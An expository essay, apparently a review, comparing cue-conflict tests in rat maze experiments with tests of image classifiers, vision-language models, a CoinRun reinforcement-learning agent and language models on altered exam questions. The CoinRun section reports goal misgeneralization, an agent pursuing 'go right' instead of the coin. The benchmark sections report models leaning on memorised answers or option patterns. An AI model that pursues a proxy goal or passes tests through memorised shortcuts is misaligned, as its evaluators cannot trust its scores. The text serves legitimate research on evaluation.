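The rats that had lost their sight after training scored 3.16 by place and 3.33 by arm. Both scores are above the 2.44 expected from random choice, and neither differs significantly from the 3.125 expected from a rat that forgets its first three choices. But these rats scored about 4.3 after the same absence when the maze had stayed still, so simple forgetting does not explain the lower scores. Dale and Innis suggest that the rats were using cues in the room, perhaps sounds, together with cues on the maze, and that they treated the maze as new when the two no longer matched.

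The rats could also have followed places on some trials and arms on others. Suppose a rat followed places on half of the turned trials, as accurately as the sighted rats did, and arms on the other half, as accurately as the rats blinded before training did. It would average (3.89 + 2.59)/2, or 3.24, by place and (2.80 + 3.83)/2, or about 3.32, by arm. These averages fit the observed scores at least as well as 3.125 does.

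The four rats probably did not split into two that always followed places and two that always followed arms. Their scores by place would then have had a standard deviation of about 0.75, whereas Dale and Innis's statistical test implies one of about 0.25. But each rat could have switched between places and arms from trial to trial. Scores on single trials would help show whether the rats switched or started afresh, because a rat that switched should more often have a perfect score, either by place or by arm, than one that started afresh.

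The two blind groups may have differed because of how much practice they had without sight, rather than because one group had once seen the maze. The rats blinded before training had done about 30 trials without sight, and those blinded later only about 10. After another 20 trials, the second group might have come to rely on the arms too. With four rats in one group and six in the other, the comparison is too small to show which explanation is right.

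Zoladek and Roberts's blind rats had also learned the task while they could still see, but after a minute away they found only about three new arms in their last five choices, even though nobody had moved the maze's arms. Dale and Innis's rats found 4.3 after a longer absence.

Several differences between the experiments could account for this. Dale and Innis's maze had walls, which may have given a blind rat more to feel or smell, and their rats had chosen the first three arms for themselves. Zoladek and Roberts also played white noise on every trial of their two most disorienting tests, while Dale and Innis did not mask the sounds of their room. Noise had made no difference in Zoladek and Roberts's earlier tests, but those tests had disoriented the rats less, and a disoriented rat may need a sound from a fixed place to work out where it is.

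Repeating Dale and Innis's experiment with white noise added would test whether the rats blinded after training used sounds as their room cue. If they did, masking those sounds would leave them only the arms to follow, and their score by arm on turned trials should rise.

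## Scrambled landmarks and long practice

Olton and Samuelson moved the maze's arms and left the room unchanged. Suzuki, Augerinos and Black (1980), in *Stimulus control of spatial behavior on the eight-arm maze in rats*, moved the landmarks instead. They hung a large circular curtain around an eight-arm maze so that the only landmarks the rats could see outside it were ones the experimenters had chosen and could rearrange. There were seven of these landmarks, according to Greene and Cook (1997), in *Landmark geometry and identity controls spatial navigation in rats*.

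### Rotating the landmarks and scrambling them

In Brown and Moore's (1997) *In the dark II*, the experimenters briefly interrupted the trial after a rat had visited some of the arms. Sometimes they rotated the whole set of landmarks around the maze during the break, keeping the order the same. The rats followed the landmarks, choosing the arms that now stood next to landmarks they had not yet visited.

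The 1976 exchange could not distinguish rats that looked at the room from rats that tracked their own turns. Inside the curtain, a rat that relied on its turns, on scent, or on sounds from the building would have gone to different arms from a rat that relied on the landmarks. The rats chose arms according to the landmarks.

In the other condition, the experimenters kept all the landmarks but rearranged them haphazardly, so each had new neighbours. This time the rats became much less accurate.

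Suppose the landmarks included a lamp and a fan, and a rat had already visited the arms beside them. If it remembered only "lamp, fan", it should have coped with either change, because it could still avoid the arms now beside the lamp and the fan. Many psychologists therefore concluded that rats remember how landmarks are arranged, in something like a map of their surroundings.

Rats may not need a complete map to produce this result. A rat looking down an arm probably sees the landmark at the end together with parts of the neighbouring landmarks. If it remembered each arm by that view, scrambling the landmarks would change most of the views, while rotating them would leave every view intact. Greene and Cook also cite evidence for simpler memories. In one experiment, rats returning to a single arm relied mainly on where one landmark stood in relation to it. In another study, a model that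 treated the arms as unrelated could account for rats' choices on the radial maze.

In later experiments, both the landmarks and their arrangement affected how rats searched. Greene and Cook trained ten rats to find food on six of 24 poles in a curtained arena, always in the same positions relative to six objects. The rats' searches depended on the number, identity and arrangement of the objects. In *The effect of disrupting configural information on rats' performance*, Civile, Chamizo and colleagues (2014) had rats swim to a hidden platform surrounded by four hanging objects. Swapping objects made the rats worse at finding it, mostly because of the two objects nearest the platform. The rats also did badly when the experimenters turned a set of landmarks halfway round but left another directional cue in place. So even a rotation that keeps the landmarks in order can disrupt rats that also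 use a cue that doesn't move.

### Choosing by place without a view of the room

Brown and Moore completely blocked the rats' view of anything outside the maze. The centre of the maze was a lidded plastic rubbish bin, and its eight arms were white plastic pipes that let in light but no recognisable shapes. The rats still collected the food efficiently. At first, though, the maze stayed still during each trial, so the rats could have been avoiding arms that carried their own scent.

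In the second experiment, each of the 14 rats first had to visit four randomly chosen arms. The experimenters then took the rat out for about a minute, turned the maze to a random position and put food only in the four places the rat had not visited. The rats needed an average of 7.1 choices to find all four, whereas choosing at random would have taken 17.

That comparison flatters the rats. Suppose a rat forgot its first four visits completely but never repeated a later choice. It would work through the eight places in random order, and the last of the four with food would come, on average, at choice

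4 × 9/5 = 7.2.

The total therefore gives almost no evidence that the rats remembered the first four visits. The places they chose are better evidence. The rats were less likely to enter places they had already visited than places they had not, whichever pipe was now there. They also avoided pipes they had already used, although this no longer helped them find food.

Neither turning patterns nor scent could explain why the rats avoided places they had visited, so Brown and Moore conclude that the rats kept track of those places using cues from their own movements. These cues come from inside the animal, so they are neither intra-maze nor extra-maze. But the experimenters had lifted each rat out into the room and back, and Brown and Moore acknowledge that a glimpse of the room may have helped the rat orient itself.

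For a third experiment, they lined the pipes with patterns such as stripes, dots and checks, leaving one pipe plain. They trained 12 new rats, keeping each pattern in the same part of the room even when the pipes moved. After three forced visits and a break of about two and a half minutes, these rats also tended to avoid the places they had visited, which still had the same patterns.

Then the experimenters began moving the patterns during the break. On five trials they turned the whole set halfway round, and on another five they shuffled it. The food moved with the patterns. In their first five choices, the rats found an average of 3.1 unvisited patterns after a rotation and 3.05 after a shuffle. Both are close to the 3.125 expected if the rats had forgotten their forced visits. Neither places nor pipes had any detectable effect on the rats' choices, so the rats were not following those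 instead.

This test put the two cues in conflict, and neither dominated. The rats could have ignored the patterns and relied on their own movements, as the earlier rats apparently had in plain pipes. Brown and Moore suggest that the rats had instead combined the patterns and their sense of position into a single memory, which was useless once the two conflicted.

The disruption was complete, but there was little to disrupt, because even before the patterns moved, 84% of the rats' choices after the first were to a neighbouring arm, perhaps because a lamp in the middle of the bin restricted their movement. Brown and Moore also did not reproduce the difference between rotating and scrambling that Suzuki, Augerinos and Black had found. They warn against reading much into this, since their rats did not follow the moved patterns in either condition.

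### A room is local too

A rat that uses the room to find its way does not necessarily understand its task better than one that uses a scratch on an arm, because a window is specific to one laboratory just as a scratch is specific to one arm. Inside the curtain, all the rats could see around the maze was a handful of objects that the experimenters could rearrange during a short break. Following extra-maze cues is therefore not yet general competence, which for this task would mean being able to collect the food efficiently wherever the maze stood.

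The scrambling experiment does not show that the rats lacked general competence, either. They made their first choices with the landmarks in one arrangement and had to finish with them in another. If the houses on a street changed places while a postman was halfway down it, he might deliver some letters twice, and we would learn little about how well he could manage a new street. A fairer test would scramble the landmarks between trials, so that the rat completed a whole trial in the new arrangement. Like moving the maze to an unfamiliar room, this would show whether the rat's skill depended on the surroundings it had trained in.

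Greene and Cook tested four other rats in their arena with the food on a new set of poles every day, so the rats could not use the landmarks to work out where to start. Their first six choices never became better than chance, but with training they needed fewer choices to find all the food. They had apparently learned to avoid parts of the arena they had just searched. This skill did not depend on knowing where the food would be, but the rats had practised it among the same six objects and might not have done as well among different ones.

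### From a place to a turn

Rats can also change which cue they follow while the room stays the same. Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression*, trained rats in a cross-shaped maze. Each rat always started from the same arm and found food in the same side arm. If a rat started in the south and the food was in the west, it could succeed by going to the western arm or by turning left, and an observer could not tell which it was doing.

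The experimenters tested each rat twice by starting it from the north arm, opposite its usual start, once on Day 8, after 28 training trials, and again on Day 16, after 56. A left turn from the north leads east, so a rat that went west was choosing by place and one that went east was repeating its turn.

Three minutes before each of these tests, the experimenters injected salt water or lidocaine into either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits. The lidocaine, an anaesthetic, temporarily shut down the region that received it.

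| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Mostly place | Mostly turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Mostly turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Mostly place | Mostly place |

Rats with both brain regions working went to the place on Day 8 and repeated the turn on Day 16. Shutting down the hippocampus on Day 8 left rats with no preference, so they do not seem to have had a strong turning habit yet. By Day 16 they had the habit, but they still remembered where the food was. When the experimenters shut down the caudate nucleus, the rats went back to the place. Packard describes the place memory as "un-masked" in *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*. An ordinary test on Day 16 would have correctly shown that the rats were following a habit, but it would have been wrong to infer that they no longer knew where the food was.

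Scores on ordinary trials could not have shown the change, because both methods led to the food every time. A cue test describes an animal only at one stage of its training. If Packard and McGaugh had stopped after Day 8, they would have had good evidence that their rats chose by place, but that evidence would have been out of date about a week later.

The timing of the change varies, and it may not happen. Whyte (2009), in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, describes a 2003 experiment in which five of six rats chose by place after 20 trials, but the preference had reversed by the next test, after 40 trials. Cahill, Vousden and colleagues (2018), in *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum*, trained 12 rats on a similar schedule and found no overall shift. About half chose by place on Day 8, and the same proportion did on Day 16. In another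 group of 16 rats, a clear majority still chose by place after 21 days.

Eight of the 12 rats switched between the two tests, although their speed in reaching the food had levelled off by Day 5. They seem to have changed cues while their speed held steady, but the switching could also be chance. If every rat had chosen at random on both tests, at least eight would have switched about 19% of the time. A single choice is enough to compare large groups but is weak evidence about any one rat.

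Test conditions, as well as the amount of training, affect whether rats choose by place or repeat a turn. According to Goodman's (2021) review *Place vs. Response Learning*, rooms with plenty to look at favour choosing by place, while bare rooms and stress favour repeating a turn. In water mazes, rats sometimes start by repeating a turn and later switch to choosing by place. In one experiment, giving rats a second memory task during training prevented the usual shift to repeating a turn.

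Some of these rats may have learned a direction rather than a place. Going west from the junction takes a rat to the same arm whichever end of the cross it starts from, so an experimenter has to slide the maze sideways to distinguish the two. When Whyte did this sort of test with 33 rats in a water maze, repeating a turn and heading in a constant direction were each more common than going to the original place. The radial maze has the same ambiguity because each arm points in its own direction. Exchanging the arms, or rotating them around the centre, cannot show whether a rat remembers where an arm ends or which way it points.

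### Shutting the rat in between choices

Practice can also hide differences between animals with the same score. Dubreuil, Tixier and colleagues (2003), in *Does the radial arm maze necessarily test spatial memory?*, trained some rats on the ordinary radial maze and confined others in the centre for 5 or 10 seconds after each arm. Olton had introduced this confinement in 1977 to stop rats from going round the maze.

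After nine days, the confined and unconfined rats were equally accurate, though the unconfined rats often went round the maze clockwise and the confined rats never did. When the experimenters swapped the conditions, the rats trained with confinement still did well, but those trained without it could not do the task. Their earlier accuracy had depended on being able to move straight from one arm to the next.

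The confinement had to last long enough to be useful. Closing the doors and reopening them at once stopped the rats from going round clockwise, but they seemed to find other methods that did not need spatial memory, the ability the maze was supposed to test.

A rat that visits the arms of a maze in order may still be able to remember where it has been. Dale (1986), in *Spatial and temporal response patterns on the eight-arm radial maze*, reported four rats that began every trial by visiting eight neighbouring arms in turn, yet paused once they had visited them all. Dale and Innis's rats could abandon their pattern after an interruption, but they were interrupted only once per trial, whereas Dubreuil and colleagues confined their rats after every choice.

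Surprise may also have caused some of the failure. Being shut in for the first time could upset a rat, while no longer being shut in probably would not. Several more days of testing with confinement would help separate these explanations. Rats that were only startled should recover quickly, as Curtis's did by their second night in darkness, while rats that had never learned to keep track of the arms would need longer.

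## Images with mismatched texture and a game with a moved coin

Dubreuil and colleagues' two groups of rats were equally accurate until the experimenters changed the conditions. Image classifiers raise the same difficulty, because a program that correctly labels a photograph of a cat might be using the animal's outline or the texture of its fur, which nearly always appear together.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

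Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two cues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard kind of image classifier at the time, trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet.

The first tests used silhouettes and line drawings, which keep an object's shape but have little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people on these pictures. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they could have made errors because the pictures looked unfamiliar. A conflict test reduced this problem because its pictures looked more like photographs.

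To make the images with mismatched texture, the experimenters took 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 categories. They used only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They then applied style transfer, which keeps the contours of one picture but gives it the surface patterns of another. This produced 1,280 images, including one with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The experimenters excluded 80 of them because the shape and texture came from the same category.

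People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of the 16 categories. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. An answer from a person or a network counted only if it matched the shape or the texture, and the result was the share of those answers that matched the shape:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

The share was 95.9% for people, but 42.9% for the network AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. People and networks had both recognised almost all of the original pictures. As with Dale and Innis's sighted and blind rats, the difference in the cues they followed showed only when the cues conflicted.

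The experimenters then trained another ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every picture had the surface patterns of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer helped, and this network's shape share was 81%. A ResNet-50 could therefore learn to use shape, but it had little need to on ordinary ImageNet. Another network was modified so that it could use only patches nine pixels square, and not how distant patches were arranged. Its top five guesses still included the right label for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. On the repainted pictures, a network with the same restriction scored 10%. A network could thus score fairly well on ImageNet without recognising whole shapes.

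### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the tests that used conflict images. The texture also carried colour and fragments of contour. It covered the background as well as the object, so more of the picture supported the texture answer. People had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second objection. Removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures had.

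Burgert and colleagues instead ran removal tests on 800 ordinary photographs. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape (the form of an object's parts) by doing the same with a 6×6 grid. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table shows the share of original accuracy that people and two versions of ResNet-50 kept.

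| Feature disrupted or removed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, newer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

Losing local shape hurt performance by far the most, and Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. But networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

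A network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still recognize objects without it. Suppose a network adds up evidence, with texture worth three points and shape worth two. An ordinary cat scores five points as a cat. A cat with an elephant's skin scores three as an elephant and two as a cat, so the network always answers "elephant" and its shape share is zero. If the experimenters smooth away the texture, "cat" still wins by two points, and accuracy does not fall. The conflict test shows which cue outweighs the other, but experimenters need the removal test to see whether the remaining cues are enough. Olton and Collison had made much the same objection to the 1976 maze experiment.

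In removal tests, it is hard to remove equal amounts of two different features. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. But these measures are not on a common scale. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that shifting a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowered the shape measures, although the object was as recognisable as before.

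Jiang and colleagues therefore estimated how much each change blurred the distinctions between categories. Using a fixed set of hand-designed image features, they calculated a ratio J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and defined the damage as

1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures).

When texture and shape were damaged equally, all five CNNs that Jiang and colleagues tested kept less accuracy after blurring, which reduced the texture, than after warping, which disrupted the shape. This suggests that the networks relied more on texture after all. But Jiang and colleagues had also changed the methods of removal, and their blur weakened contours too, lowering one of the shape measures to 57% of its original value. Whether these CNNs appear to rely more on texture or on shape still depends on how the experimenter removes each one.

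The conflict result is firmer, but its size depends on how the answers are counted. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network naming the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape share as one with 80% and 20%. When they tested a large set of CNNs on the 2018 images with every ImageNet label available, the networks named the shape in 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%. When only a preselected set of categories counted, the figures were 20% and 30%. The implied shape share is about 16% by the first method and 40% by the second, but the networks named the texture more often than the shape under both.

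The human figure may be inflated, because some of the people who answered by shape in 2018 may have been unable to make out the texture. Kim and colleagues measured how much people agreed about what they saw in these images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

### Models that take instructions

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, so a tester can ask them to use a particular cue. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the 2018 images to a range of these models as multiple-choice questions. The models' shape shares ranged from 53% to 74%, higher than ResNet-50's but well below people's. Rewording the prompt moved one model's share between 49% and 72%. Instructions also affect people, whose shape share fell from 96% to about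 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape.

More recent models differ widely in which cues they follow. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues tested several families of openly available models on seven other conflicts between cues. In one, the name of one object was written across a picture of another. The smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the pictured object 29% of the time and the largest 97%, while people chose it 68% of the time. In another, the image combined the coarse outlines of one object with the fine detail of a second. People chose the first object 80% of the time, but no model did so more than 61%.

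The experimenters also ran a forced-reliance test, in which they told four models which cue to use. The models could almost always name the object on the left or the right when asked, but were much worse at naming the one in the background. Even with prompts optimised for the task, InternVL3.5-8B named the background object correctly 59% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 63%. Both reached 97% when the experimenters left the models unchanged but added a short sequence of trained inputs alongside the picture, so the earlier failures reflected the limits of the prompts rather than of the models.

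Tests that remove visual cues can distinguish models with similar scores on ordinary images. In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) asked models to name 1,160 Pokémon characters, first from full-colour pictures and then from silhouettes. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, scored 79% and 78% on the colour pictures. On the silhouettes, GPT-4.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23%. The silhouettes removed colour, texture and internal contours together, and were at most 200 pixels across, so the drops cannot be attributed to the loss of texture alone.

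### Moving the coin

The second experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a program, usually called an agent, tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

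In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places the agent could reach, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, much as Carr and Watson's rats had run past their food into the wall.

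The score alone would have been misleading, because an agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The difference may just reflect the trained agent's greater skill at dodging enemies. Another agent, which they had trained further to seek the coin, reached 71.7%, only 16 points above the crude program. The trained agent's behaviour was more revealing than its score. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

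When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more variety in placement helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere in it. In both cases, going right no longer always led to the coin during training.

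### A wrong goal and a missing skill

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways of failing such a test. An agent can die or get stuck because it lacks a skill, or it can have the skill to get past every obstacle but arrive at the wrong place because it has learned the wrong goal. Either way it misses the coin and earns nothing, so the experimenters also had to record whether the agent reached the end of the level. It usually did, still running, jumping and avoiding enemies in levels it had never seen.

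They also tried to express the distinction mathematically, using scripted paths on a 20×20 grid. For each path, they compared two explanations: that something was heading for a particular square, or that it was following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever lay directly ahead. The first explanation had a probability of 0.9999 when the path led efficiently to the goal's former location, but 0.07 when the path wandered because the starting point had moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex settings.

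A "goal" in this sense describes where the behaviour leads. The agent might have had only a tendency to press right and jump when something was in the way. We also cannot completely rule out a missing skill. The agent may have been bad at reaching coins behind it, since training had given it little reason to turn back, but that would not explain why it ran past coins that had been ahead of it.

Knowing that an agent has learned the wrong goal does not tell us which goal it has learned. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just going right. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent continued through it each of the 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the system that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the system had learned to use different cues.

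Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It picked the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to outweigh colour among 12 maze agents, each trained to reach a single object. Agents trained on one object and then another still tended to favour features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, agents learned less about the second object's new features, a blocking effect similar to the one seen in Chamizo's rats.

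## Exam questions with changed wording, numbers and answer options

Much of the evidence about language models comes from written exams, whose questions researchers can alter as they altered mazes and pictures. A model that answers an exam question correctly may have the skill the exam is meant to test, but it may also have memorised the answer, picked up on a statistical pattern left by the question's writers, or benefited from the answer format.

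### One question, three alterations

In a question adapted from *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? The options are (A) 180, (B) 190, (C) 290 and (D) 195. The answer is B, since 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

A model trained on this question might recall the answer, 190, without working it out. To find out, a tester can change Friday's 44 to 46, which makes the correct answer 46 + 58 + 92 = 196, and offer both 190 and 196 as options. This is a conflict test because recalling the original answer gives 190 and doing the arithmetic gives 196.

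The writer made each wrong option by changing one digit of the right answer, so 190 is the only option that differs from each of the others by a single digit. A model could choose it without doing any arithmetic. Showing the model only the four numbers, without the question, makes this a forced-reliance test, because the model has to rely on patterns like this one.

The third alteration changes the format but keeps the question and its numbers. The tester can relabel or reorder the options, or remove them and ask for a number. If the score changes, the model was sensitive to the format, which is irrelevant to the problem.

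These tests can overlap. A model that picks 190 with the question hidden may be using the pattern in the digits, or it may have memorized this set of options. Testers can rule out memorization by writing new questions after the model's training has ended.

### New names, numbers and wording

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that some models had trained on the original questions, and hypothesised that models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

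They also treated the variation in scores as a sign of fragile reasoning. Across the 50 sets of questions, Phi-3.5-mini's best score was about 15 points above its worst. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that occasional slips in arithmetic would produce this much variation anyway. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82%. If it had an 82% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of

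100 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 3.8 points,

and the best of 50 such scores would typically be about 17 points above the worst.

The general decline was also uncertain. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately, 21 showed no significant difference between the old and new questions, three did significantly worse on the new ones, and one did better. But a small drop is easy to miss with only 100 original questions. When they analysed several unrelated models together, they found weak evidence that models did worse on the new versions.

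Even a real drop in scores might have come from harder arithmetic. In the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed in full, a child's toys originally totalled 62, but the new versions used totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of completing that question's arithmetic by 4.5 points. The model's score on the benchmark fell by 5.9 points.

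Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the complete set of questions and confirmed that the new numbers tended to be larger. They retested 20 of the models, all small by 2026 standards, comparing each question with its own variants, and found a significant change in scores for only eight. For four of these, the change was no longer significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers. In another test, they asked models to write a short program so that a computer did the arithmetic, and the change in phi-2's score disappeared. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

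Rewording a question avoids the problem of larger numbers but can introduce others. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on paraphrases, and 54.5% on versions that described the question's subject indirectly instead of naming it. But GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, scored nine points higher on them than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the originals, which is so low that a fault in the test seems likely. The lower averages are therefore weak evidence that familiar wording was helping the models.

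### Five small kiwis

The most widely cited result in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding an irrelevant clause to each question. In the kiwi question, for example, the added clause was that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Two models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five and answered 185. Every model did worse on questions with such clauses, and one model's accuracy fell by more than 65 points. Ivanova and colleagues agreed that these drops were statistically significant.

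*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its altered questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. The models' scores fell about as much as in 2024, when GPT-4o had gone from 94.9% to 63.0%. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and kept only 117. It rejected, for instance, a remark that three of a player's baskets were later reclassified as two-pointers, which a reasonable person might use to correct the total. On the remaining questions, the models' scores fell by zero to two points, too little to distinguish from zero.

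Improvements in models cannot explain this, because the new test used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model seems to have responded to the content of the clauses. Pupils usually expect the information in an exam question to matter, and a model's use of an ambiguous clause may reflect the same expectation.

However, the check relied on a language model to decide which clauses were irrelevant, so it may have removed the ones most likely to mislead language models. A second model often disagreed with the first about the same clauses, although the drop was negligible whichever model's judgments were used. Giving the rejected questions to people would help. If people ignored the clauses and the models did not, the original criticism would still hold.

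### When the altered question is harder

A standard objection to all these experiments is that a model may do worse on an altered question because it is harder, in which case the drop is not evidence of memorisation. The size of the numbers in *GSM-Symbolic* illustrates this problem. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed a partial control in *MATH-Perturb*. They made two altered versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems, changing as little text as possible and always changing the answer. The original method still worked on the simple version but not on the hard one.

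One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten at a round table, are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the second presenter must be sitting between the first and the third. This is true for a third of the consecutive arrangements, so the answer becomes 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its mistakes, it solved the original problem instead and answered 1/12.

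All 18 models did much worse on the hard versions. o1-mini scored 94% on the originals, 95% on the simple versions and 78% on the hard ones, and GPT-4o scored 67%, 62% and 39%. The small edits in the simple versions did little harm by themselves. Huang and colleagues had asked for hard versions that needed more advanced skills, so some of the larger drop must come from difficulty. They inspected 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, usually of a method. Samples this small give only a rough estimate of the true shares.

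In another experiment, they gave the models the same hard problems again, this time with the original problem and its solution as an example. The large commercial models corrected 24–40% of their earlier errors but also got many problems wrong that they had previously got right, and most models' scores barely improved. Difficulty cannot explain the new errors, because the hard problems had not changed. Some answers would probably have changed on a second attempt anyway, but the example seems to have both helped and misled the models.

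Their data allow a third control, because the benchmark has one part published for training models and another for testing them. If the simple versions were merely harder, scores should fall on both parts.

| Model | Training part, original | Training part, simple version | Test part, original | Test part, simple version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 35% | 24% | 26% |
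| GPT-4o | 69% | 61% | 64% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| o1-mini | 94% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

When the problems were altered, MetaMath-13B lost 25 points on the training part and none on the test part. Memorisation explains this difference much better than difficulty does. Llama-3.1-8B shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by a similar amount on both parts. The altered problems may have been harder for it, or it may have seen both parts in training, since both are public.

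### Replacing the right option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers" without changing the questions themselves. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them.

All six models did worse on those 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other four lost between 26 and 38 percentage points, with Llama-3.3-70B falling from 81% to 43%.

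The changed questions set a different task, although Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning was unchanged and that a model that really reasoned should therefore have kept its score. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a candidate can pick the best option without being sure that it is right. Here the candidate has to be confident that all the other options are wrong. For 32 of the original 100 questions, the replacement did not pass the clinician's check. The models may also have learned a habit about format, that "none of the other answers" is seldom correct.

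Two controls would help to separate these explanations. Doctors could take both versions, to show how much harder the new one is. The experimenters could also make a sham change by replacing a wrong option with "None of the other answers", which would introduce the unusual option without removing the right answer. Bedi and colleagues report neither control. Their experiment shows that the models did better when the right answer was among the options, but it does not separate memorisation from the extra difficulty or the unfamiliar format.

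### Answering without the question

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested whether a model can find the right answer from the options alone, by training one to choose among them with the question hidden. On MMMU Pro, a benchmark of questions about images with ten options each, the model scored 51% without seeing the image or the question, compared with 10% for guessing. It scored 87% on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, which had seemed more resistant because models without this training do worse on it than on HellaSwag when they see only the options.

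Models may still ignore such traces when they can see the question, as the rats in Curtis's 1931 experiment ignored the floor. The special training may also have taught the model to find traces it would not otherwise have used.

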